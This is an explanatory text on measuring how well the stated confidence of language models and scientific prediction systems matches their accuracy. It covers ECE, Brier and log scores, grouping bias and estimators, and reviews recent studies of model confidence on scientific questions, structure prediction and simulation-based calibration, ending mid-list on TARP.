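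## Compute calibration from stated confidence

A tester can compute calibration for any system that gives a probability with each answer:

1. For each question, record the answer and the stated probability that it is right. A language model can write this as a number from 0 to 100.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Group answers with similar confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%.
4. Find the mean confidence and the share of right answers in each group.
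5. Plot the share right against the mean confidence, with one point per group.

This plot is a reliability diagram. In a calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal, where confidence equals the fraction of answers that are right. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the group's mean confidence, because the midpoint of the group's confidence range is misleading when the answers cluster near one end of it. Each point also needs an error bar. If 40 of the 50 answers in a group are right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, or about 6 percentage points.

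Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. System A states 60% confidence in every answer. System B states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 30% in the rest.

| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| B | 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| B | 30% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

### Two scores that disagree

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For N answers in total, and n answers in a group with mean confidence c and share right a,

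ECE = Σ (n/N) |a − c|,

where the sum runs over the groups. A's ECE is 0. B is 10 points too high in one group and 10 points too low in the other, so its ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean of (c − y)² over all answers, where c is now the confidence in a single answer and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A gets 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. B gets

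(40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.7² + 30 × 0.3²)/100 = 0.21.

(Lane notes that the original definition gives values up to 2, twice the modern ones, so readers should check which version a paper uses.)

A has the better ECE, but B has the better Brier score and is more useful for most purposes. A chemist with time to follow up only 50 answers would pick B's confident ones and find 40 right. With A, the chemist would have no basis for choosing, and about 30 of 50 randomly picked answers would be right.

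The Brier score splits into three parts that explain the disagreement:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

Calibration error here is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Base uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy.

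| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

B's miscalibration is also easy to fix. Replacing 90% with 80% and 30% with 40% brings its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.20, although the tester should confirm this on new questions. Relabelling in this way can't improve A, because all its answers have the same stated confidence.

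The split is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. Lane points out that if every answer has a different stated confidence, each becomes its own group and the calibration term equals the whole score.

### Proper scoring rules

System A is a base-rate predictor, a trivial baseline that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence. Anyone can turn a better system into one. *JUCAL* (2026) describes replacing every top probability with the model's average accuracy, which brings the ECE to zero but discards the information about individual cases. Doing this to B would lower its ECE from 0.10 to 0 but raise its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

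The Brier score avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated probability equals the true one. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating a confidence of c gives an expected score of 0.16 + (c − 0.8)², which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.17 at either 70% or 90%. The mean absolute error, |c − y|, isn't proper. Its expected value for the same answer falls from 0.32 at a stated 80% to 0.20 at a stated 100%, so exaggerating confidence improves the score.

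The log score, another proper rule, is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). It is 0.67 for A and 0.62 for B. It penalizes confident errors much more severely than the Brier score does, and a single wrong answer at 100% makes it infinite. This can easily happen with language models. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on about 79% of those. A faulty answer key can also make the score infinite by marking a right answer wrong, so the Brier score is usually the safer choice.

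The Brier score also has a weakness when the probability is for the system's own answer being right, because a system that deliberately gives wrong answers at 0% confidence gets a perfect score. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of language models in several languages, contains a milder example. Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.42, but its Brier score there, 0.196, was nearly its best outside English. Its accuracy in Chinese had collapsed. A system that gets 2 of 100 answers right and gives 44% confidence every time would produce the same two figures, since 0.42² + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.196, and that Brier score is better than the one for System A, which is perfectly calibrated.

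This happens because the base uncertainty depends on the accuracy and is tiny when almost every answer is wrong. Dividing the Brier score by the base uncertainty reveals the problem. B's score is 0.21/0.24, or 88% of what a base-rate predictor with the same accuracy would get. The collapsed system's score is ten times what its base-rate predictor would get. A Brier score should therefore appear next to the accuracy and the three parts.

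### Small groups

Even a perfectly calibrated system has an ECE above zero in a finite test. Suppose a group has ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 50% and a true 50% chance of being correct. The number of correct answers will differ from 5 by 1.23 on average, which is a gap of 0.12 between accuracy and stated confidence. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so gaps in different groups don't cancel. A system whose groups all look like this would have an ECE of about 0.12.

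With 100 answers per group, the figure falls to 0.04. It is also lower when confidence is far from 50%. For ten answers, each with a 90% chance of being correct, it is 0.07. Because the figure shrinks as groups grow, the ECE of an unchanged system falls as the test gets longer, as Lane notes. ECEs from tests of different lengths therefore aren't comparable.

A simulation shows how large an ECE a calibrated system would get by chance on any test. The tester randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using its stated confidence as the probability that it is right, then computes the ECE and repeats the process a thousand times. For B's 100 answers, the simulated ECE would average about 0.04 and reach 0.10 in about 3% of repeats, so B's miscalibration is probably real.

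### The number of groups

B's mean confidence over all 100 answers is 60%, the same as its accuracy, so its ECE with one group is 0. With two groups it is 0.10. Splitting a group can never lower the ECE, because gaps that cancelled within the group now count separately. If every answer is in its own group, even System A has an ECE of 0.48.

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a small example with nine images of cats, dogs and toads. The same model has an ECE of 0.104 with five groups of equal width and 0.176 with ten.

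Language models make ECE more sensitive to how answers are grouped because they state so few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values accounted for 78–92% of its answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 with ten groups of equal width, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. That is a rise of 24%, though the paper's text gives up to about 13%. With ten groups containing equal numbers of answers, ECE was 0.051.

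Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 answers and gets 48 right, then states 95% on another 50 and gets 44 right. If both values fall in one group, the mean confidence is 92.5%, the share right is 92%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.005. If they fall in separate groups, the gaps are 6 and 7 points and the ECE is 0.065. When a model uses only a few values, giving each value its own group is better because it avoids arbitrary boundaries. The gaps will still be noisy for values that appear only a handful of times.

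The number of groups matters less when the miscalibration is large. *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed Llama 3's ECE for the non-English languages with 10 to 25 groups, and the ECE stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. The grouping almost certainly doesn't explain an ECE that large, though it may explain a difference of 2 percentage points between two papers.

### Errors that cancel between subjects

Grouping by confidence can also hide differences in accuracy between kinds of question. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 100 chemistry questions. It gets 48 of 50 right in organic chemistry and 32 of 50 in biochemistry. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is 0, but a biochemist who trusts the stated confidence will expect 20% of the answers to be wrong when 36% are.

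Lane describes a grouping diagram for finding such cases. It divides the answers in each confidence group into two sets, chosen to make their accuracies as different as possible. This search will always find some difference by chance, so the tester should choose the division on half of the questions and measure the difference on the other half. Computing the ECE separately for subjects fixed in advance is simpler, but each ECE is then noisier because it is based on fewer answers.

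Expected calibration error (ECE) can also hide large relative errors on rare events. If a model gives a 0.1% chance of a dangerous side reaction in every case and the true rate is 1%, the ECE is only 0.009, even though the model understates the risk tenfold. Dividing the expected number of events by the observed number gives 0.1, which makes the error obvious.

### Why no method can estimate ECE in every case

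Using finer groups exposes more miscalibration, but only up to a point. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecast whose values differ very slightly between cases. In a version adapted to answers, a model might state 74.9% confidence whenever it is right and 75.1% whenever it is wrong, and be right 75% of the time. Its ECE is about 0 with ordinary groups, but 0.376 when answers are grouped by exact confidence.

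If confidence can take any value, such as 0.73124 for one answer and 0.73191 for the next, no value repeats, so the tester sees only one outcome at each value and can't estimate the share of correct answers there. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states the resulting limit for the squared version of ECE, which equals the calibration term of the Brier score.

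The limit follows from comparing two imaginary systems whose confidence is always very close to 50%. In the first, every answer has a 50% chance of being right, so the calibration error is zero. In the second, answers are always right at half of the exact confidence values and always wrong at the other half. These values differ only in their far decimal places, and the right and wrong ones follow no pattern. Confidence and accuracy therefore differ by about 0.5 at every value, which makes the squared error 0.25. In any test, both systems' results look like coin tosses. An estimate of 0.125 is wrong by 0.125 for both, and any other estimate is further off for one of them. More questions don't help, because each new answer comes with a new confidence value.

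For any estimation method, some pattern of outcomes makes the average estimate off by at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is a confidence within a range that the system uses. At c = 0.5, this minimum error is 0.125.

Real systems are very unlikely to behave like the second one, but ruling it out requires an assumption. One mild assumption is that accuracy doesn't swing up and down too often as confidence rises. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, consider this reasonable for trained classifiers, since higher scores should generally go with a higher chance of being right. They also give a method that works without this assumption by adding a small random change to each confidence value. This smooths out any jagged pattern and barely affects how well the classifier works.

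Such guarantees require a lot of data. Even the second method needed about ten million answers to bound the calibration error to within 0.01 or 0.02. Ordinary ECE did very well in three of the four simulated cases, but in the fourth its error stayed large regardless of the amount of data. Ordinary ECE is therefore often a good estimate, but one can't tell from the test data alone whether it is good in a particular case.

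Rossellini and colleagues show that a tester can check ECE without assumptions if the system gives only a limited set of confidence values. The language models in Dai and Wang's study each used 15 to 28 different values, so their ECE can be measured with enough answers at each value.

### Better estimates

Hanada and Futami distinguish two errors in an expected calibration error (ECE) computed by grouping predictions. Chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise the estimate, while overconfidence and underconfidence within the same group cancel out and lower it. Using more groups reduces the second error but increases the first.

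Groups with equal numbers of answers are a good default for systems with continuous confidence values. No group is nearly empty, and Lane and Pavlovic both cite evidence that this grouping gives less biased estimates than groups of equal width. However, a group can cover a wide range of confidence values where answers are sparse, and if 40% of answers have the same stated confidence, the boundaries split those answers arbitrarily.

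The number of groups should grow more slowly than the number of answers. Chatterjee and Barber found that keeping 20 answers per group left an upward bias at every test size. One proposal they cite makes the number of groups proportional to the cube root of the number of answers, so a test eight times as long has twice as many groups. Another method, ECE-sweep, uses the largest number of groups for which accuracy still rises from each group to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements. With this method, the tester doesn't have to choose the number of groups, but it could hide a real drop in accuracy as confidence rises.

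A debiased estimate of calibration error subtracts the amount that chance is expected to add. For a group of n answers, of which a fraction a are correct, the amount subtracted from the squared gap is a(1 − a)/(n − 1). The corrections for B's two groups are 0.003 and 0.005, which reduce the calibration error from 0.010 to 0.006. The correction matters most in short tests. It can produce a negative result, which means the test detected no miscalibration beyond chance.

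No such subtraction works exactly for ordinary ECE. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimate exists even in the simplest setting, and instead learns a correction from some of the answers and tests it on the rest. The new estimate is an average over the held-out answers, using stated confidence minus outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) where the correction lowers the confidence, and outcome minus stated confidence where it raises it. For B's answers at 90%, a downward correction gives (10 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.1)/50 = 0.10, the true gap. For a calibrated system, any correction only fits noise, so the estimate is zero on average. The estimate is never too high on average, but a low value can also mean that the method failed to find the right correction.

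Chatterjee and Barber also avoid groups. They sort the answers by confidence and subtract each answer's confidence from its outcome. They then multiply the differences for each pair of neighbours and average the products. In a calibrated system the products average zero. Where the system is overconfident, both differences in a pair tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. In a test with four sentiment classifiers on product reviews, their estimate was closer to the reference calibration error than grouped estimates were, although the reference was itself a debiased grouped estimate from 50,000 reviews.

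Someone who acts only on answers above some confidence cutoff may prefer Cutoff Calibration Error, proposed by Rossellini and colleagues. For each range of confidence, the tester adds up the stated confidences in that range, subtracts the number of right answers in it, and divides by the total number of answers. The measure is the largest result, ignoring sign, over all possible ranges. For B it is (45 − 40)/100 = 0.05. A tester can estimate it without assumptions, but the proven margin of error is so wide that guaranteeing an estimate to within 0.05 with 95% probability would take about 200,000 answers. The estimate's actual error is probably much smaller than the proven margin.

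### Intervals and discrimination

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these scores. The tester draws a new set of answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recomputes the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval for a single ECE will usually exclude zero even for a calibrated system, because ECE can't be negative, so the simulation described earlier is a better test for miscalibration.

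Intervals work better for the difference between two systems that answered the same questions. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied how calibration changes when small models are quantized, or stored with less precise numbers to save memory. Of 80 changes in ECE, only 11 had intervals that excluded zero. About four would do so by chance, and the 11 had no consistent direction. Without intervals, a reader could have taken any of the 80 as an effect of quantization.

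Discrimination should be measured separately, usually with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. System A gets 0.5, the value for no discrimination. System B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,200 pairs and ties in 1,000, so B's AUROC is (1,200 + 500)/2,400 = 0.71. Dividing all of B's confidences by ten would not change its AUROC, so AUROC can't replace a calibration measure.

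Abbas and colleagues show why ECE should be reported with AUROC. The two largest calibration losses in their study came from models leaning more towards one answer. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and a model always answers "yes" with 62% confidence. Its ECE is 0.02. If quantization raises its confidence to 85%, the ECE jumps to 0.25, which looks like serious damage. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

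## Judge the confidence that current systems report on scientific questions

A researcher who can run only three of ten possible experiments would like to know which outcomes can be predicted without an experiment. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can help. Its 405 tasks are based on physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers that appeared after March 2025, a cutoff chosen to keep the results out of the models' training data. Each task describes a set-up and asks for the outcome, such as how fast the current through a light-sensitive film settles when the light comes on. Fifteen models answered without web search, and human experts answered tasks close to their own fields. The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the answer, the task's difficulty, and its feasibility, meaning how well the outcome can be predicted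 without doing the experiment.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23% | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 17% | 4.7 |
| Human experts | 20% | 3.0 |

The experts were no more accurate than the better models, but their feasibility ratings were far more useful for judging which predictions to trust. They got about 5% right where they rated a prediction impossible without the experiment, and about 80% where they rated it very feasible. The models got about 20% right whatever their confidence or feasibility rating. The experts answered about 82 of the 405 tasks correctly, so at 80% accuracy, the group they rated very feasible held at most about 100 tasks.

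The models did better on the tasks that experts rated more feasible, but the models' own ratings don't identify which outcomes are easier for them to predict. Extra background from an expert raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average and left their confidence almost unchanged.

Sehwag and colleagues call all this calibration, but a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so the ratings can only test discrimination. The experts may also have had an advantage over the models. In a published example, one expert predicts a particle-physics result by citing an earlier run of the same detector, including the figure number, and rates the prediction very feasible. If other experts also looked for precedents, which the models couldn't do, some of their good judgement came from knowing whether they had found one.

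### Stated chances on open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model for its probability of solving each problem before it tried. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The instructions limited the list to problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It then worked on them until 1 September, with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

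Khaitan and colleagues dropped 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, and it had wrongly described five of those as open. Two more had faulty wording that let the model answer without solving the intended problem, and three weren't clear true-or-false questions. The model solved nine of the other 87, all with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

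| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The stated chances average 61.7% and add up to about 54 solved problems, six times the actual number. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.513, which is the overall gap between the average stated chance and the 10.3% of problems solved, because every group is overconfident. The Brier score is 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time or the 0.093 from stating the base rate every time.

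Nearly all of that error comes from the stated chances being too high on average. Lowering every one by 51 percentage points would bring the Brier score to about 0.087, slightly better than the base-rate predictor, but nobody could have known the right correction before seeing the results.

The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that its probabilities can help decide which problems to try first. The evidence is weak, since a random ranking would put four or more of the nine solved problems in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The successes also weren't independent, because the model solved two of the problems with one argument and three with another, which leaves about six separate successes.

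The selection rule may also have exaggerated the overconfidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, and its estimates are off by 20 points, half of them too high and half too low. Its estimates are right on average, but if only the problems it puts at 50% are selected, it will look overconfident by 20 points. The study can't separate this effect from general overconfidence, because the model stated no chances below 50%. Random errors would have to be very large, though, to account for a gap of 51 points.

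### The form of the question

The same model can be well calibrated on one kind of question about a scientific advance and badly calibrated on another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 17,429 questions based on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The questions include multiple-choice questions about which technical approach will lead to an advance and yes-or-no questions about whether a particular result will appear by a given date.

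GPT-5.4 correctly answered 79% of the multiple-choice questions about advances made after its training data ended. Over all the multiple-choice questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.033, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.022, and the other four models' were at least 0.2. On the yes-or-no questions, all six models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.16 to 0.31, and their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

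The models did about as well as a baseline that always answers "no". Their scores average accuracy on "yes" questions with accuracy on "no" questions, and the baseline gets 50% by that method. Wu and colleagues say the models did worse than the baseline, but they compare the models' scores with 57%, which is the share of all yes-or-no questions with the answer "no".

The "no" questions need care because Wu and colleagues made them by altering real findings. One paper reports that interactions between metal atoms dominate in certain catalysts. The altered question asks whether a method will show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. It is marked "no" because the paper's abstract doesn't mention that limit, but the result may still be true.

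On a sample of advances from after GPT-5.4's training data ended, unrestricted web search lowered the model's ECE from 0.152 to 0.039 on the original questions but raised it from 0.211 to 0.527 on the altered ones. The model probably found the real paper and answered "yes" to both versions. Some of those answers ignored a condition that mattered, and others may have been reasonable readings of the question that the answer key marks wrong.

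A tendency to favor one answer also distorts calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no". When it answered questions about later advances without search, its confidence was 45 points above its accuracy on the original questions and 12 points below it on the altered ones. A tester would have found severe overconfidence using only the original questions, or mild underconfidence using only the altered ones.

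### Hard questions and easy questions

Measuring how a model's confidence changes with difficulty requires questions of known difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

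US life tables supply the real probability. Suppose that, of 100 men who reach 80, five die at 84, six at 85 and six at 86. A guess of 85 then has a 17% chance of being right to within a year. The tester can compare the stated confidence directly with that figure, without grouping answers or relying on an answer key that could have a single outcome wrong.

The test covered eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On the hardest questions, which allowed an error of only one year, the models reported an average probability of 34.2% when the real probability was 9.6%. They were underconfident on the easiest questions. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect.

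A model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones without any special bias. If it states 60% confidence on every question, it is 30 points overconfident on those it gets right 30% of the time and 30 points underconfident on those it gets right 90% of the time. Any model whose confidence changes less than its accuracy will show a milder version of this effect. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation for the effect in people.

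They also measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. On their scale, 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty, and 0 means that it adjusts fully. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models averaged 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and reported an average of 80% confidence in guesses that had a 53% chance of being right. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported an average of 53.4% confidence in guesses that had a 53.8% chance of being right.

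The effect appears in other subjects too. Across the study's six question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On SciQ, a set of fairly easy science questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Whether a model is found to be overconfident on science therefore depends heavily on which questions the tester chose. At 20% accuracy, a model can be underconfident by at most 20 points but overconfident by as many as 80.

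### Accuracy and calibration in the same models

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability from 0 to 100 with every answer. The questions are private, so models can't have trained on them. A quarter involve picturing moving objects, a quarter precise arithmetic, and a quarter exact words from well-known books. The rest are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. None of them is a research question.

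The paper's main finding is that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated. The evidence that their calibration differs is weak. Both models have a Brier score of 0.103, so any difference in score is smaller than the rounding, and the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy and discrimination.

There is better evidence for the broader point that accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable confidence. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score for picking an answer at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, had the worst score, 0.367, because it was often confident and wrong about objects and book passages. Within the GPT-5 family, the scores were 0.141 at the low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high setting.

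One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question, and scored 0.105 at 70.5% accuracy. (The volunteer's results for the four kinds of question average only 66%.) Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's raw score is nearly equal, but dividing each score by that of a base-rate predictor with the same accuracy gives about 50% for the volunteer and 72% for Gemini. The volunteer's confidence was therefore more informative, though one person's result doesn't show how people in general would do.

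The better models reported about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but answered correctly far more often than that. Some of the wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the test's author intended. If so, these questions don't reliably test whether a model can recognise a pure guess.

### Confidence scores and agreement in structure predictors

Structure predictors also report confidence scores. For a drug-like molecule bound to a protein, the score is usually the interface predicted TM-score (ipTM), the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how accurately it has placed the two relative to each other. A chemist could use it to pick the best of several predicted poses, or to decide whether to trust that pose at all.

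Broster, Popovic and colleagues tested both uses on seven models, including AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). They collected 13,396 sets of 25 poses, each set from one model for one protein and molecule. They counted a pose as correct if it was within 2 Å of the experimental pose and reproduced most of that pose's contacts with the protein.

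| How the pose is chosen | Right, all sets | Right, sets with both right and wrong poses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Highest overall confidence | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Highest ipTM | 60.4% | 61.4% |

Choosing a pose by ipTM gains only 1.8 points over choosing at random, mainly because the 25 poses are all right or all wrong in about three-quarters of the sets. In the remaining quarter, choosing by ipTM gains 7.1 points but still gives a wrong pose nearly 40% of the time.

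ipTM is more useful for deciding whether to trust the chosen pose. Its average AUROC for that is 0.757, but agreement among the 25 poses does better, at 0.866. Broster and colleagues measure agreement with what they call the CORE score:

1. For each pose, find the distances to the three most similar other poses.
2. Count any distance above 2 Å as 2 Å, and divide each by 2 Å.
3. Average the results over all the poses, and subtract the average from 1.

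A pose whose nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 Å away contributes (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2 to the average. If every pose contributes 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If no pose has another within 2 Å, the score is 0. Simpler measures work nearly as well. For example, the average distance between poses has an AUROC of 0.848.

CORE's clearest advantage over ipTM is in finding failures. Among the tenth of sets with the lowest CORE scores, the chosen pose was right 5.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the tenth with the lowest ipTM. Among the highest-scoring sets, the figures were 96.1% for CORE and 92.1% for ipTM.

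Geometry explains part of this. Two poses that are each within 2 Å of the truth can't be more than 4 Å apart, so if two poses are further apart, at least one is wrong. But agreement between poses doesn't show that they are right, because 25 wrong poses can be identical, like the wrong gene lists that language models repeated in all ten runs. Broster and colleagues found that in practice wrong poses usually differ from one another. The average distance between poses was 0.30 Å in sets where all were right and 3.11 Å in sets where all were wrong.

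Agreement reflects more than whether the model has seen something similar in training. When the CORE score was high but the complex was unlike the training data, 82% of the chosen poses were right. Only 31% were right when the score was low but the complex was similar to the training data.

The CORE score requires 25 predictions per molecule, and it may not work as well on future models. Some molecules bind in more than one position, and a model that reproduced all of those positions would get a lower score without being less accurate. Neither the CORE score nor ipTM is a probability. To get one, a chemist has to record how often poses with a given score turn out to be right, then check the result on new molecules.

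### Why the results differ, and what could change them

The language model studies differ on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Confidence hardly separated them in SciPredict, while in Confidence Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's answers were clearly more often right when its confidence was higher. The mix of questions probably explains some of the difference. If a model gets 95% of one kind of question right and 25% of another, and reports those figures as its confidence, its AUROC is 0.86 with equal numbers of each kind, even though its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within either kind. Confidence Bench combines arithmetic that most models get right with questions they can only guess at. SciPredict's tasks are more alike, although the experts could still sort them.

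The timing of the question also matters. Khaitan and colleagues asked for a probability before the attempt, when the model could only guess how the work would go. After the attempt, the model didn't claim a solution for 75 of the problems it had failed to solve. But a separate copy of the model had to check each claimed solution before it counted, and Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many the copy rejected, so the model's own judgement after an attempt remains untested.

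The rating scale may also hide differences in confidence, because a model that rates nearly every answer 4 or 5 barely distinguishes between them. Asking the same models for percentages on the SciPredict tasks would show how much of the failure comes from the scale.

Most of the models in these studies are from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. The reasoning models in LifeEval were much better calibrated than the chat models, which gives some reason to expect this. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a counterexample, and agent reliability in general has improved more slowly than accuracy. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, the newest language model here, has the largest gap between confidence and success, but it also had by far the hardest questions. Because the older models took different tests, comparing it with them can't show whether calibration is getting better or worse.

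Only repeating the same test on newer models can show that. This is easier with Confidence Bench, whose questions are private, and LifeEval, which can generate new ones. SciPredict's tasks are public and come from published papers, so a newer model may already have seen the results.

Some answer keys in SciPredict are wrong or unevenly strict, which affects its accuracy figures. For the light-sensitive film, the key accepts anything from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds, a 21-fold range. For a score of tendon healing in rats, the key accepts only 4 to 6 points. But faulty keys probably don't explain why the models' ratings failed. The experts, graded with the same keys, got about 80% right on the tasks they rated most feasible, so most of the keys for those tasks must be sound.

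## Test error bars and predicted distributions

Many scientific systems give a range or a whole distribution instead of a probability of being right. If a system gives 90% intervals for 200 cases and 164 of the intervals contain the true value, its coverage is 82%. The standard error is 2.7 percentage points, so the 8-point shortfall is about three standard errors, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

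A trivial baseline can do well on coverage too. If 90% of July days in a town have highs between 18 and 31 degrees, a forecaster who gives that range every day in July has 90% coverage. Evaluations should therefore report coverage together with the average width of the system's intervals and the baseline's.

When a method infers an unknown quantity from data, its full result is a posterior, the probabilities it assigns to each possible value after seeing the data. The probabilities it starts with are called the prior. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thrown ball. A ball that lands 13 m away may have been thrown at a low or a high angle, so the posterior for the angle has two peaks. A neural network can learn to produce such posteriors from thousands of simulated throws. The angle of a real throw may be unknown, so most tests of posteriors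 use simulated data, where the true value is known.

### Rank the truth among the samples

One simulated case can't show whether a posterior is right. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give an example in which the prior for a quantity has mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement adds noise of variance 1. Suppose the true value is 0 and the measurement is 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so its 68% interval, 0.34 to 1.76, misses the truth. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 gets a standard deviation of 2.24, and its interval contains the truth. (The paper gives the standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, which are the variances.)

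Simulation-based calibration (SBC) uses many cases:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Give the data to the method and draw samples from its posterior, say nine.
4. Count the samples that are smaller than the true value. This is the rank, from 0 to 9.
5. Repeat with new true values and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posterior is exact, the true value and the samples come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. With 200 repeats, each rank should come up about 20 times, and nearly all the counts should fall between 10 and 32. Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 repeats per bar of the histogram.

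The shape of the histogram helps identify the fault. If the posteriors are too narrow, the truth often lies outside all the samples, and the ranks pile up at both ends. If they are too wide, the ranks pile up in the middle. Samples that are too low on average push the ranks up. Correlated samples, which many conventional methods produce, also cause spikes at the ends, so the tester should thin them first.

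### Test several unknowns together

Ranking one unknown at a time misses errors in how the unknowns relate. Suppose a reading fixes the sum of two densities at 10, and each density could be anywhere from 0 to 10. A method that draws the two separately gets each range right, so both histograms are flat. But it produces pairs such as (9, 9), which contradict the reading.

Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), which Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, check all the unknowns at once:

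1. For each simulated case, choose a reference point.
2. Measure the distance from the reference point to the true answer.
3. Find f, the share of the method's samples that are closer to the reference point than the true answer is.
4. Over many cases, check that f is below 0.1 in 10% of them, below 0.2 in 20%, and so on.

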